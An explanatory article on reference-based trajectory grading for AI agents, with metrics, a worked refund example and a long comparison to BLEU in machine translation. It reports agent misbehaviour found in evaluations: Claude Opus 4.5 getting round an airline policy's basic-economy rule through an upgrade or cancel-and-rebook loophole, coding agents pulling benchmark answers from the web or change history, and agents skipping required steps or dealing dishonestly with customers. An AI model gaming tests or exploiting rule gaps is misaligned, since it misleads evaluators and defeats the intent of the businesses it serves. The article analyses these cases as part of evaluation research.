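# Reference-based trajectory grading and valid alternative solution paths

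## How an agent is graded against a reference path

Reference-based trajectory grading scores an AI agent by comparing the steps it took on a task with a recorded list of steps known to complete the same task, and giving marks for agreement. The method takes few resources and is repeatable, and several toolkits for building agents include it. However, many tasks have more than one correct route, and an agent loses marks for taking one that nobody recorded. If one agent does this more often than another, the worse agent can score higher. Researchers in machine translation had the same problem when they scored translations by their overlap with a single human translation.

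An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with a set of tools. A tool call is the model's request to run one of them, and it consists of the tool's name and some arguments, such as `get_order` with an order number. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and then the model picks its next call.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the terms used below. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The trajectory is the complete record of a trial, including the tool calls, their results and the model's reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Most of the grading tools described below compare only the tool calls in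 a trajectory.

### Where the reference comes from

For agents that operate phone screens, the reference is often a human demonstration. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperTrack, a collection of 16,080 tasks in 674 Chinese Android apps. Annotators described each task and then carried it out using five kinds of action (open, click, scroll, type, stop). They also drew a box around each item they clicked. The average demonstration has about five steps.

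Developers of business software usually have no annotators, so they write the reference path themselves or save a run of the agent. *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for Google's Agent Development Kit, does both with a customer-service agent. The developer first chats with the agent, checks the log to make sure the agent reached its answer by sound steps, and saves the session as a "golden" case. The agent then passes this test, as expected, because the test is a copy of its own behaviour. Later the developer writes more cases by hand.

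The two methods yield different references for nearly the same request, a refund on damaged order ORD-102. The saved run calls `get_purchase_history` and then `issue_refund`, because that customer also asks the agent to check the orders. The handwritten case contains only `issue_refund`. Under the strictest matching rule, an agent that always looks up the history fails the handwritten case, and an agent that never does fails the saved one.

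References can also come from other models' successful runs. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) builds references for coding tasks by merging at least five passing runs of the same task. However it is obtained, a reference proves that one path works, but it doesn't show which steps the task required and which were habit.

### The matching rules

A matching rule turns the comparison into a score. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines the common ones. Exact match gives 1 if the agent made exactly the same calls as the reference in the same order, and 0 otherwise. In-order match gives 1 if the agent made every reference call in the reference's order, even if it also made other calls. Any-order match works the same way, except that the reference calls can appear in any order.

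Precision and recall give partial credit:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{agent's calls that also appear in the reference}}{\text{all of the agent's calls}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference calls that also appear in the agent's list}}{\text{all reference calls}}$$

Precision and recall are each easy to achieve alone. An agent that makes only one expected lookup has perfect precision, and one that calls every available tool can have excellent recall. Some grading tools therefore also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

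Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent's action equals the reference action at that step. It is common in work on phone and computer screens, where Qu and colleagues report it as "exact match" per step. The shared name causes some confusion with the all-or-nothing exact match above, which is a different measure.

Toolkits differ in how strictly they compare an agent's tool calls with the reference. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* offers exact, in-order and any-order modes and reports precision, recall and F1 alongside the match result. LangChain's *AgentEvals*, an open-source package, has a strict mode, an unordered mode, a "superset" mode that permits extra calls, and a "subset" mode that forbids any call outside the reference. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* loosens the in-order rule by finding the longest sequence of tool names that the agent's path and the reference share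 in the same order, then computing F1 from its length.

ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* makes exact match the default, which many users will keep. It scores each turn of the conversation 1 or 0, then averages over turns. Google's tutorial sets the pass mark at 0.8 and describes this as requiring an 80% match. But a test with a single turn can only score 0 or 1, so a pass mark of 0.8 is as strict as a pass mark of 1.

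All these rules must also define when two calls match. By default, LangChain requires identical arguments, so a `get_weather` call for "san francisco" doesn't match one for "San Francisco" unless the developer supplies a more lenient comparison. Microsoft accepts references that list either tool names alone or names with parameters. Pydantic's trajectory rule compares only the names, and a separate check covers the arguments.

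### One refund, three attempts

A made-up case shows what the rules do. A customer writes in about a damaged order, giving a customer number and an order number, and company policy entitles this customer to $35. The reference is:

`get_user`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`

The agent also has two other tools, `find_order_by_email` and `refund_order`. `refund_order` itself checks the policy before it pays. The email is a standard confirmation, so its arguments don't depend on who sends it or by what route.

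Attempt (a) makes the reference calls with the first two swapped. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the swap doesn't affect the result. Attempt (b) calls `find_order_by_email`, `refund_order` and `send_email`, and the customer gets $35 after a proper policy check. This is a valid alternative path, meaning one that differs from the reference but completes the task without breaking any of its constraints. Attempt (c) makes the same calls as the reference in the same order, but refunds $53 instead of $35.

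| Rule | (a) swapped lookups | (b) three-call route | (c) wrong amount | (c) if the rule ignores arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In-order match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any-order match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | 5/5 | 1/3 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Recall | 5/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Step accuracy, position by position | 3/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Customer got the right refund | yes | yes | no | no |

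With arguments checked, the valid route (b) has a recall of 1/5, because only its email matches the reference, and the wrong refund (c) has a recall of 4/5. (b) does not score above (c) under any rule in the table. The three all-or-nothing rules fail both attempts when arguments are checked. Without that check, they pass (c), which paid out the wrong sum, and fail (b), which paid out the right one.

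Partial credit still leaves (b) with a low score. Pydantic's in-order score, which compares only names, is 0.8 for (a), 0.25 for (b) and a perfect 1.0 for (c). A developer can add the separate argument check, but it covers only the arguments the developer lists. The documentation's refund example lists the order number but no amount, so a $53 refund on the right order would pass. Microsoft intends its "Task Navigation Efficiency" evaluator to compare the agent with an optimal sequence. But all three of its modes would fail (b), which needs two fewer calls than the reference.

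The example is contrived because (b) is possible only if the agent has a second set of tools. An agent with only the five reference tools would have far less room to differ from the reference path. How often real agents are in a situation like (b) is an empirical question.

### Offline step scoring

The table compares finished attempts, which means that somebody ran the agent. Much of the work on screen-operating agents skips this and uses offline evaluation, in which the model predicts actions on recorded states and never acts. Qu and colleagues describe the procedure. The reference is a sequence of actions and observations,

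$$\tau = \big((a_0,o_0),(a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_T,o_T)\big),$$

where each observation is typically a static screenshot. At step $i$ the model receives the task and a history built from the reference's steps $0$ to $i-1$. It proposes an action $\hat a_i$, and the scorer compares this with $a_i$. Then the scorer moves on to step $i+1$ and shows the reference history again, whatever the model proposed. Step accuracy is the average over the path:

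$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{i=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

The comparison allows some tolerance. In Qu and colleagues' training experiments on HyperTrack, a click counts as correct anywhere inside the box that the annotator drew, a scroll must go in the right direction, and typed text must be identical. They also report a looser "type match", which requires only that the model choose the right kind of action. The two scores can differ widely. On HyperTrack, the agent AgentCPM-GUI-8B reached 82.8% on type match and 54.3% on exact match.

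Offline scoring changes how the refund example plays out. The agent behind (a) proposes `get_order` first and gets no credit for that step. At step two, the history shows that `get_user` has already run, so the agent, which still needs the order, proposes `get_order` again, and this time it matches. The agent scores 4/5, compared with 3/5 under the position-by-position comparison. The agent behind (c) also scores 4/5. It proposes the wrong amount at step four, but at step five the history shows a correct refund of $35 instead.

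For (b), the score depends on what the agent does in a situation it would not have reached on its own. If it sticks to its own tools, it proposes `find_order_by_email` at steps one and two, `refund_order` at steps three and four, and `send_email` at step five. Only the last call matches the reference, so it scores 1/5. If it adapts to the history and switches to `issue_refund` at step four, it scores 2/5. Neither score measures the three-call route, which the agent never had a chance to finish.

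This procedure is attractive because nobody has to keep 674 apps running, create accounts in them or reset them after each attempt, and two laboratories can score their models on identical inputs. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the model stays on the reference trajectory, which can affect rankings as well as scores. They propose a "semi-online" variant that puts the model's own action and reasoning into the history wherever its proposed action matched the reference. Where it did not match, the history uses the reference instead, so the model still cannot leave the recorded path.

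### Why grade the path at all

Given the scores for (b), it may seem obvious that a grader should check the database to see whether the customer got $35. Some benchmarks do this. τ-bench, which tests agents serving simulated customers of a shop and an airline, compares the final state of the database with the expected one. The case for grading paths as well is that such checks pass some runs that should fail.

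An agent can pass undeservedly by guessing. Google's tutorial uses the phrase "lucky hallucination" for an agent that states a refund amount without having called the database. Even if the amount is right this time, it may be wrong for the next customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at runs with a perfect score on τ², the successor to τ-bench, and found 11 instances in which the agent skipped the calculator that its instructions required and did the sum in its reply. One such sum was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct, so the outcome check found no error. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that final-state checks also credit some τ-bench runs that return nothing.

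Sahoo and colleagues tried to count weak successes among coding agents. Of 1,136 runs whose patches passed the tests, they classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with signs such as blind retries, repeatedly breaking and fixing the same code, or no verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. However, about 65% of the weight in the score used to assign the label comes from comparison with the merged reference runs. A sound solution that resembles none of them would also lose marks, so some of the 10.7% may be valid alternative solutions.

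A correct final state can also hide harm done along the way. The agent may have skipped an authorisation step or told the customer something false about the policy, and neither necessarily leaves a trace in the database. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and judged 27–78% of the reported successes to be "corrupt", meaning that the agent had broken a procedural rule or dealt dishonestly with the customer. The standard was broad (leaving a customer's direct question unanswered could count), and the main judge was GPT-5, which graded its own runs as well as the others, though the researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand. They checked whether each run was consistent with the written policy and the data the agent had seen, but did not score its overlap with a reference path.

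Comparing paths also helps developers test changes to an agent. Suppose a developer edits the agent's instructions and the agent stops checking eligibility before it pays. A test set made up of eligible customers would show no difference in outcomes, but a comparison with the saved trajectory would show the missing check. ADK lists this kind of regression testing first among the uses of its trajectory score. A strict rule has some merit here, since the developer wants to know about any change and can decide afterwards whether it was a bad one.

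When a run fails, an outcome check shows only that it failed. In Microsoft's example, a low score leads the developer to a log in which the agent called `lookup_order` twice and never called `issue_refund`. Sahoo and colleagues' software marks where a run departed from the known successful ones. In a related argument for partial credit, Anthropic says that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

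These are good reasons to read the trajectory, but weaker reasons to require a particular sequence of calls. Anthropic reports that requiring one proved too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Its example refund test checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and requires three calls: one to verify the customer's identity, one to refund at most $100, and one to send a confirmation. This gives an agent much more freedom than a full reference path would, but it would still fail an agent that skipped the identity call because its refund tool did the verification itself.

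## What makes a different path valid

A path is valid if it reaches the task's goal, keeps every constraint that the task states, and causes no side effect that the task forbids. For a path $p$ that leaves the environment in state $s_p$:

$$\text{valid}(p)\iff G(s_p)\;\wedge\;\big(c(p)\text{ for every }c\in C\big)\;\wedge\;E(p)\cap F=\varnothing$$

$G$ is the goal, $C$ is the set of constraints, $E(p)$ is everything the agent changed along the way, and $F$ is the set of changes that the task forbids. The reference doesn't appear in the formula. A valid alternative path passes this test and differs from the reference.

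Constraints can apply to how the agent behaves along the way. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents that work under a written policy. Its airline agent must list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. An agent that skips this step may leave the database in the same state as one that asks. According to the policy, the booking software also accepts some forbidden changes, so the agent has to check the rules itself. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a test environment for business workflows, also distinguishes between operations that the software accepts and those that the policy permits.

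Few task descriptions list every forbidden side effect. A workable default, from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, is that a check should accept the intended outcome and reject missing, wrong or extra effects. This is strict, since any change the task didn't call for would count as a failure, even a harmless note on the customer's file. But in a company's database, most unrequested changes are unwelcome.

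A path's validity doesn't depend on how closely it resembles the reference. In the refund example, the attempt that paid $53 made the same calls as the reference but was invalid, while the valid three-call route shared only an email with the reference. An inefficient path, such as one that wastes money by looking up the same order four times, is still valid unless the task limits the number of calls. The right outcome isn't enough to make a path valid, because an agent can pay the right sum without making an identity check that the task required.

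A reference can also be invalid. According to the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench have known faults in grading or specification. HAL left these tasks out of a cleaned-up set. Some had answer keys that violated the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that follows the policy on such a task will differ from the reference because the reference is wrong.

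### Seven kinds of departure

Suppose the company in the refund example has three rules. The agent must work out the amount from the policy before it pays, it may pay only the person who placed the order, and it must not change anything else in the account. For each rule, the table gives one departure from the reference path and a change to the scenario that would alter the verdict.

| Departure | What the agent does | Valid? | The verdict changes if |
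|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered steps | Looks up the order before the customer | Yes | it pays before it checks the policy |
| Equivalent tool | Uses `find_order_by_email` instead of `get_order` | Yes | the customer has two orders and the agent refunds the wrong one |
| Shortcut | Skips `get_user`, because the order record already shows the buyer's customer number | Yes | the company requires `get_user` as an identity check |
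| Longer but safer route | Looks up the order again just before paying, in case a colleague has already refunded it | Yes | it also puts a hold on the account and never lifts it |
| New strategy | Files a damage claim through a separate tool, which applies the policy and pays the $35 | Yes | it cancels the whole $60 order and bills $25 for the undamaged items |
| Lucky success | Guesses $35 without checking the policy | No | no rule requires the check |
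| Exploit of a flaw in the rules | Pays $20 and then $15, because a refund above $20 needs a manager's approval | Disputed | the rule clearly covers the total for an order, which makes the split invalid |

Reordering two steps is harmless when neither depends on the other's result or authorization. An agent that pays before checking entitlement gives this customer the same $35, but it would also pay a customer who was entitled to nothing.

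Cancelling the order and billing for the undamaged items also leaves the customer $35 better off, but it creates a cancelled order and a new invoice, which might void a warranty or cause accounting problems. The company's rule about the rest of the account makes this path invalid. Without that rule, someone would have to ask the company whether the extra records matter.

If no rule requires the check, the lucky guess is a valid path, even though the agent's method is faulty. A tester can expose the fault by repeating the task with customers who should get $20 or $50.

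Agents can also exploit flaws in the test. The US standards agency NIST describes coding agents that were asked to fix bugs in an earlier version of a program and found information about later versions by searching its change history. Other models looked up benchmark answers online. When the evaluator Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Few people would want to give credit for these runs, but the decision is harder when the agent does the work and the written rules seem to allow its route.

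### The basic-economy ticket

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, produced a well-known dispute of this kind. In τ²-bench, one language model plays a service agent and another plays the customer. The airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 2,000 reservations. In the task that Anthropic publicised, a distressed customer with a basic-economy ticket wants to fly two days later. Three of the policy's rules matter here:

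- The agent may not change the flights on a basic-economy reservation.
- It may change the flights on other reservations, as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same.
- It may change the cabin on any reservation that the customer hasn't started using, including basic economy, "without changing the flights". The customer pays the difference if the new cabin costs more and gets a refund if it costs less.

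The expected answer was a refusal. Opus 4.5 instead reasoned that it could upgrade the customer to economy, as the cabin rule allows, and then change the flights, since the reservation would no longer be basic economy. It noted that this would cost the customer more. Anthropic describes the same route in the system card, a technical report on the model, but with an optional downgrade at the end. Anthropic also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification".

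τ²-bench can score a task in several ways. Barres and colleagues list five:

- a comparison of the final database with the expected one;
- a check that the agent gave the customer certain information;
- tests of specific conditions in the final state;
- plain-language conditions on what happened in the run;
- "action matching", which requires every call in the recorded solution to appear somewhere in the run.

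Each task uses a subset of these tests. In the telecom part, only the tests of the final state count. One telecom task begins with the customer's phone in airplane mode and its SIM card loose. The recorded solution turns airplane mode off and then reseats the card, but an agent that has the customer reverse the order should also pass, because the test checks only whether the phone has service.

A task whose correct answer is a refusal leaves much less room for valid alternative paths. The expected database contains the customer's original booking, so a database comparison counts any change to that booking as an error, whatever steps led to it. Opus 4.5 changed the booking and so failed to match the reference outcome. A more lenient rule for comparing steps would not have helped.

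Barres and colleagues describe the original τ-bench's instructions as an attempt to ensure a single solvable path. Their own reviewers read simulated runs to look for faults, including "non-unique solutions", but a review like this can easily miss a route that no agent took in those runs.

Anthropic's accounts of the episode differ in tone. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company called the route "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it was marked as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. It added that in other contexts a clever way around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means gaming the rules or objectives of a task. Anthropic was more critical in the system card, where it said that the behaviour conflicted with the policy's "apparent intent" and reached an outcome that "the policy was designed to prevent". In its later guide to evaluations,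 it wrote that the model had "failed" the task as written but had found a better solution for the user. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, responded to the system card by asking whom the model was supposed to be aligned to. The dispute is about whether the airline's wishes were met, since the customer did get the flight he wanted.

The policy's wording supports this route. The cabin rule explicitly mentions basic economy, and no rule keeps the old restrictions on a reservation after an upgrade. The airline also gets paid, because the customer buys a more expensive ticket that allows changes. Basic-economy customers can already switch flights in some cases, since anyone who booked within the past 24 hours may cancel and then buy a new ticket. An agent can only follow the rules it has. Anthropic advises in its guide that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task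 description, and this policy did not mention a ban on indirect changes.

However, the rule against changing basic-economy flights presumably has a purpose, such as keeping the cheapest tickets inflexible. Upgrading, changing the flight, and then downgrading defeats that purpose. The airline has to refund the fare difference after the downgrade, so the customer could end up with a basic-economy ticket on a different flight and have paid little for the change. One could also read "without changing the flights" as a condition on the cabin change, in which case upgrading in order to change the flights breaks the rule. Opus 4.5 quoted this sentence in its reasoning, noted that the customer did want to change the flights, and looked for a workaround. A human employee who did the same without asking a supervisor might get into trouble.

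The upgrade followed by a flight change seems valid, because it follows the rules as written and the airline charges the price it set for the better cabin. If so, the failing mark was under-credit. The version with a downgrade is much more like the split refund, and only the policy's author could settle whether it is valid. Cancelling and rebooking is valid if the customer booked this morning, but it clearly breaks the policy if the customer bought an uninsured basic-economy ticket last month and the airline is still operating the flight.

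Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification. This is some evidence that the model was trying to follow the rules as it understood them and that the specification was at fault. However, we would also expect this result if the model were looking for gaps in the rules to exploit.

For Anthropic, a good task is one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two airline managers could easily disagree about this one, so a pass or a fail on it is weak evidence about the agent. Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models, and it wrote a corrected version:

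| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks and about ten points apart on the corrected ones. The loophole explains an unknown part of that gap, because the corrections also dealt with other errors in set-up and grading. Anthropic also made these corrections to a test on which it reports its own models' scores. But Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, evidently accepted that some of the tasks were faulty, since it says in its announcement of the next version, *𝜏³-Bench*, that it adopted fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others for incorrect expected actions and ambiguities.

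### When the path is part of the task

Some tasks specify the path as well as the goal. Under τ²-bench's retail policy, the agent must begin by finding the customer's account from an email address, or from a name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. This requirement answers the question left open by the shortcut in the refund example. An agent that skips the lookup has made an error, whether or not it needed the result, and a grader that deducts marks for this isn't biased.

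For each step in a reference, a test designer can ask whether the agent must still take that step if it has already achieved the step's purpose another way. If so, the step itself is required. If not, only the purpose is required, and the grader should accept any permitted way of achieving it.

The order of steps can be part of the task too. In one of Sierra's banking examples, a customer disputes a transaction, and the agent may have to block the card first, then file the dispute, and only then credit the customer provisionally. A thief can keep spending until the agent blocks the card, so blocking it last could be costly. Yet Sierra measures success by the updates to the database, so an agent that did these steps in the wrong order could pass if the final records were right.

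Medicine has many tasks of this kind. A clinical guideline may set out a decision pathway, an ordered series of questions about the patient that leads to a recommendation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* that a model that skips steps or takes them out of order can reach a decision that looks correct but is unsafe or hard to review. Their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, draws on 2,274 guidelines in English and Chinese. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a decision tree. Each route from the root to a final decision became a reference pathway, 42,353 in all, and GPT-5.2 wrote a fictional patient case for each. The model under test receives the guideline and the case, so it has the rules it is supposed to follow.

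To grade a pathway, a second language model rates how well each of its steps matches each step of the reference, and the researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They then line up the two pathways by dynamic time warping, a method for aligning sequences of different lengths while keeping both in order. Pairing two steps with a match rating of $m$ costs $1-m$, and the method finds the alignment with the lowest total cost. The final score, which they call the pathway consistency cost, is the average over the $K$ pairs in that alignment:

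$$\text{PCC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-m_k)$$

A lower cost means that a model followed the pathways more closely. Of the 16 models tested on full case summaries, GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, 28.4%, but it reached the right decision in only 63.1% of cases. Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest accuracy, 75.8%, and a cost of 41.2%. In a harder version of the test, the model has to ask for the patient's information one question at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in that version, but Chen and colleagues show a case in which it reached the right decision after omitting some steps, reversing others and asking redundant questions.

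The instruction was to follow the guideline, so departing from its requirements is an error here even when the decision is right. But the score probably also penalises some harmless departures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pathways do not cover every possible clinical workflow. They also found 90% agreement between the score and human judgement, but the annotators were choosing which of two pathways was more consistent with the reference, not which was safer for the patient.

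Suppose the reference consists of questions A, B and C, in that order, and that a matching step is rated 1 and any other step 0. A model that asks A and C but omits B gets a penalty of 1/3, while a model that asks all three in the order A, C, B gets a penalty of at least 1/2. If B is a question about drug allergies that the doctor may ask at any point before prescribing, the omission should get the larger penalty. A grader could avoid this error by recording which steps the guideline requires and which of those must come before others, and accepting any order for the rest.

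## What happened when translations were scored against one reference

Translators have at least as much freedom as agents do. After six years of running machine translation contests, Koehn (2011) remarked in *What is a Better Translation?* that ten translators will translate any sentence of reasonable length in ten different ways. Yet researchers have mostly scored their systems by overlap with a single human translation. They do this for a practical reason, according to Way (2018) in *Quality expectations of machine translation*. Developers set aside part of the paired text they collected for training and use it as the test. Human raters also judged many of the same systems, so there is a good record of where the scores went wrong.

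### How BLEU works

The most widely used score is BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), which researchers at IBM invented in 2001. It measures how many n-grams a system's output shares with the reference. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or punctuation marks, so "in charge of" is a 3-gram.

The calculation begins with precision, counted over n-grams instead of tool calls. Plain precision is easy to cheat. If the reference contains the word "the" once, an output consisting of "the" seven times would have a one-word precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which brings this output down to 1/7. For each length $n$,

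$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count of }g\text{ in output},\ \text{count of }g\text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of }n\text{-grams in output}}$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams in the output. BLEU uses lengths one to four. Single words show roughly whether the output has the right vocabulary, and longer runs show whether the words are in a sensible order.

The metric then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. This mean is low if any one precision is low, and zero if any one is zero, so an output with all the right words in a badly wrong order can't score well.

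A very short output can have high precision, just as a single expected tool call can, so BLEU adds a brevity penalty. If the output has $c$ words and the reference $r$,

$$BP=\min\big(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\big),\qquad\qquad \text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and most researchers multiply it by 100.

### One airport, several translations

Koehn (2024), in *Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, lists ten human translations of one Chinese sentence. Take this one as the reference:

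"Israel is in charge of the security at this airport."

The first three rows of the table are other translators' versions of the same sentence. The last row is an invented mistranslation, which adds "not" to the reference.

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $BP$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli side was in charge of the security of this airport. | 8/12 | 6/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 1 | 42.4 |
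| Israel is responsible for safety work at this airport. | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0.90 | 28.3 |
| Israel is responsible for the airport's security. | 6/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Israel is not in charge of the security at this airport. | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 1 | 76.9 |

The "Israeli side" version is the clumsiest of the three human translations and scores highest, because it happens to share the phrase "in charge of the security" with the reference. It uses "of" twice but gets credit for only one. "Israel is responsible for the airport's security" is probably the best English of the three. It scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

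The mistranslation scores higher than all of them. Koehn also complained in 2011 that BLEU gives the word "not" the same weight as any other word, even though leaving it out can badly mislead a reader. The $53 refund in the earlier example scored well because it differed from the reference in only one place, though that was the place that mattered.

The ranking of the human translations also depends on which translation is used as the reference. If the reference had been "Israel is responsible for the airport's security", the "Israeli side" version would have scored 0 instead of 42.4, and the "safety work" version would have scored 29.1.

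This is unfair to BLEU in one respect, since its designers meant it for whole documents. BLEU normally pools the matches and totals over all the sentences before dividing, so a sentence with no long matches lowers the score a little instead of reducing it to zero. Pooling also averages out chance agreements between a system's wording and the translator's. However, if one system's wording is consistently closer to the reference translator's than another's, a larger test set won't remove its advantage.

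Even good human translators do poorly on this score. Koehn describes experiments that scored human translations against other human translations. They scored barely higher than machine output, if at all, although they were better translations.

### The 2006 critique

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a higher BLEU score was neither sufficient nor necessary for a better translation.

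Their argument that it isn't sufficient rests on word order. BLEU doesn't check where in the sentence a matching n-gram occurs. Suppose an output has $k$ words, and $b$ of its two-word runs match the reference. Cut the output wherever two neighbouring words do not form a match. There are $k-1$ neighbouring pairs, so this makes $k-1-b$ cuts and leaves $k-b$ pieces. No matching n-gram crosses a cut, which means that one can shuffle the pieces without losing a single match. At least

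$$(k-b)!$$

arrangements of the same words therefore score as well as the original. Their example is a machine translation of a news sentence about a prisoner's flight to Miami. It has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, which gives $8!=40{,}320$ arrangements, including one that begins "which will he was". For some sentences from a leading system of the time, the number exceeded $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing can also be swapped for any others: in the Miami sentence, "black" and "helicopters" would do as well as "when" and "taken".

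Callison-Burch and colleagues called this a theoretical point, and real systems don't shuffle their output. The number of possible orderings also shrinks as an output gets closer to the reference. Still, BLEU can accept thousands of garbled orderings while giving no credit for a synonym that isn't in the reference. Any-order match has a similar defect when it is used to grade agents, since it accepts a refund issued before the policy check and rejects a call to an equivalent tool.

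The argument that a translation can be better without a higher BLEU score rests on two cases in which human raters disagreed with BLEU. The first is NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where the entry that human judges ranked 1st of seven came 6th on BLEU. In one reference translation, an Iranian politician "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The judges' favourite used "will not attend" and "interfering" instead, and its two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning it conveyed. The system that came 2nd on BLEU didn't make clear that the politician was staying away. It got 3 and 2 for adequacy, yet had about as many matching n-grams as the favourite. The paraphrases earned no credit even though NIST supplied four references for each sentence.

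The favourite was an unusual entry. English speakers who knew no Arabic had assembled it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six were fully automatic statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to maximise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in human ratings BLEU could account for ($R^2$), with and without the unusual entry:

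| Human rating | All seven entries | Six similar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

With only seven points, one outlier can shift any correlation this far, so the exact figures don't mean much. The more informative result is that BLEU was a good guide when the systems were built alike but a bad one once a different kind of system was included.

The other case tested this directly, with fully automatic systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial translator that used hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French-to-English text from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They trained one statistical system on the whole collection and the other on only 1/64 of it, an amount chosen to bring its BLEU score close to Systran's but still above it. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each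 system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. The statistical systems had learned from the same kind of text as the references, whereas Systran's rules produced different wording.

Callison-Burch and colleagues wanted to keep BLEU, which was inexpensive and made a lot of research possible. They recommended it for tracking small changes to one system and for comparing systems with similar strategies, but not for comparing systems that work in radically different ways. They also suggested revisiting ideas that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as analysing syntax or working out which sense of a word the writer meant.

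### Why references favour some systems

Human translations differ from text written directly in the same language. Linguists call the result "translationese". *Translationese and Its Dialects* (Koppel and Ordan, 2011) distinguishes the traces that a particular source language leaves from the effects of translating as such. *SMT with Prediction of Translationese* (Twitto, Ordan and Wintner, 2015) names four causes: translators simplify, spell out what the original left implicit, prefer conventional phrasing, and carry over features of the source language. Twitto and colleagues stress that this is a statistical tendency and not a sign of poor translation.

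The English headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" has more than one correct German translation. A standard translation follows the English almost phrase by phrase, with the bells falling silent because churches in Harlem have problems. A German speaker who rewrote that translation freely produced another correct one, which means "The problems in Harlem's churches make the bells of St. Martin's fall silent".

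When the reference translator has followed the English source phrase by phrase, a machine translation system that does the same will often put its phrases in the same order and so match longer runs of words. If a system instead recasts the sentence as a German journalist might write it, the matching runs are shorter. Scoring against this reference therefore rewards closeness to English, which few readers of German want.

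In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained a model to rewrite machine translations as more natural text, a technique known as automatic post-editing. The model learned to recover ordinary target-language text after it had been machine-translated into English and back. They tested it on translations from English into German, French and Romanian. Human raters preferred the edited versions in all three languages, but BLEU fell when the test consisted of original English text with human translations as references.

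Translationese in the source text can also distort a test. To save money, organisers often used the same sentence pairs to test both directions, so systems had to translate some text that was itself a translation. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) found that this inflated even the human ratings, and that removing such text changed some rankings. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) found that the correlation between BLEU rankings on original and translated source text could be as low as 0.106.

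Language models also show this tendency, even though they have read vast amounts of natural text. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found significant translationese errors in all the models it tested and attributed them to the training stage in which models learn to translate from examples.

### The same systems against a rewritten reference

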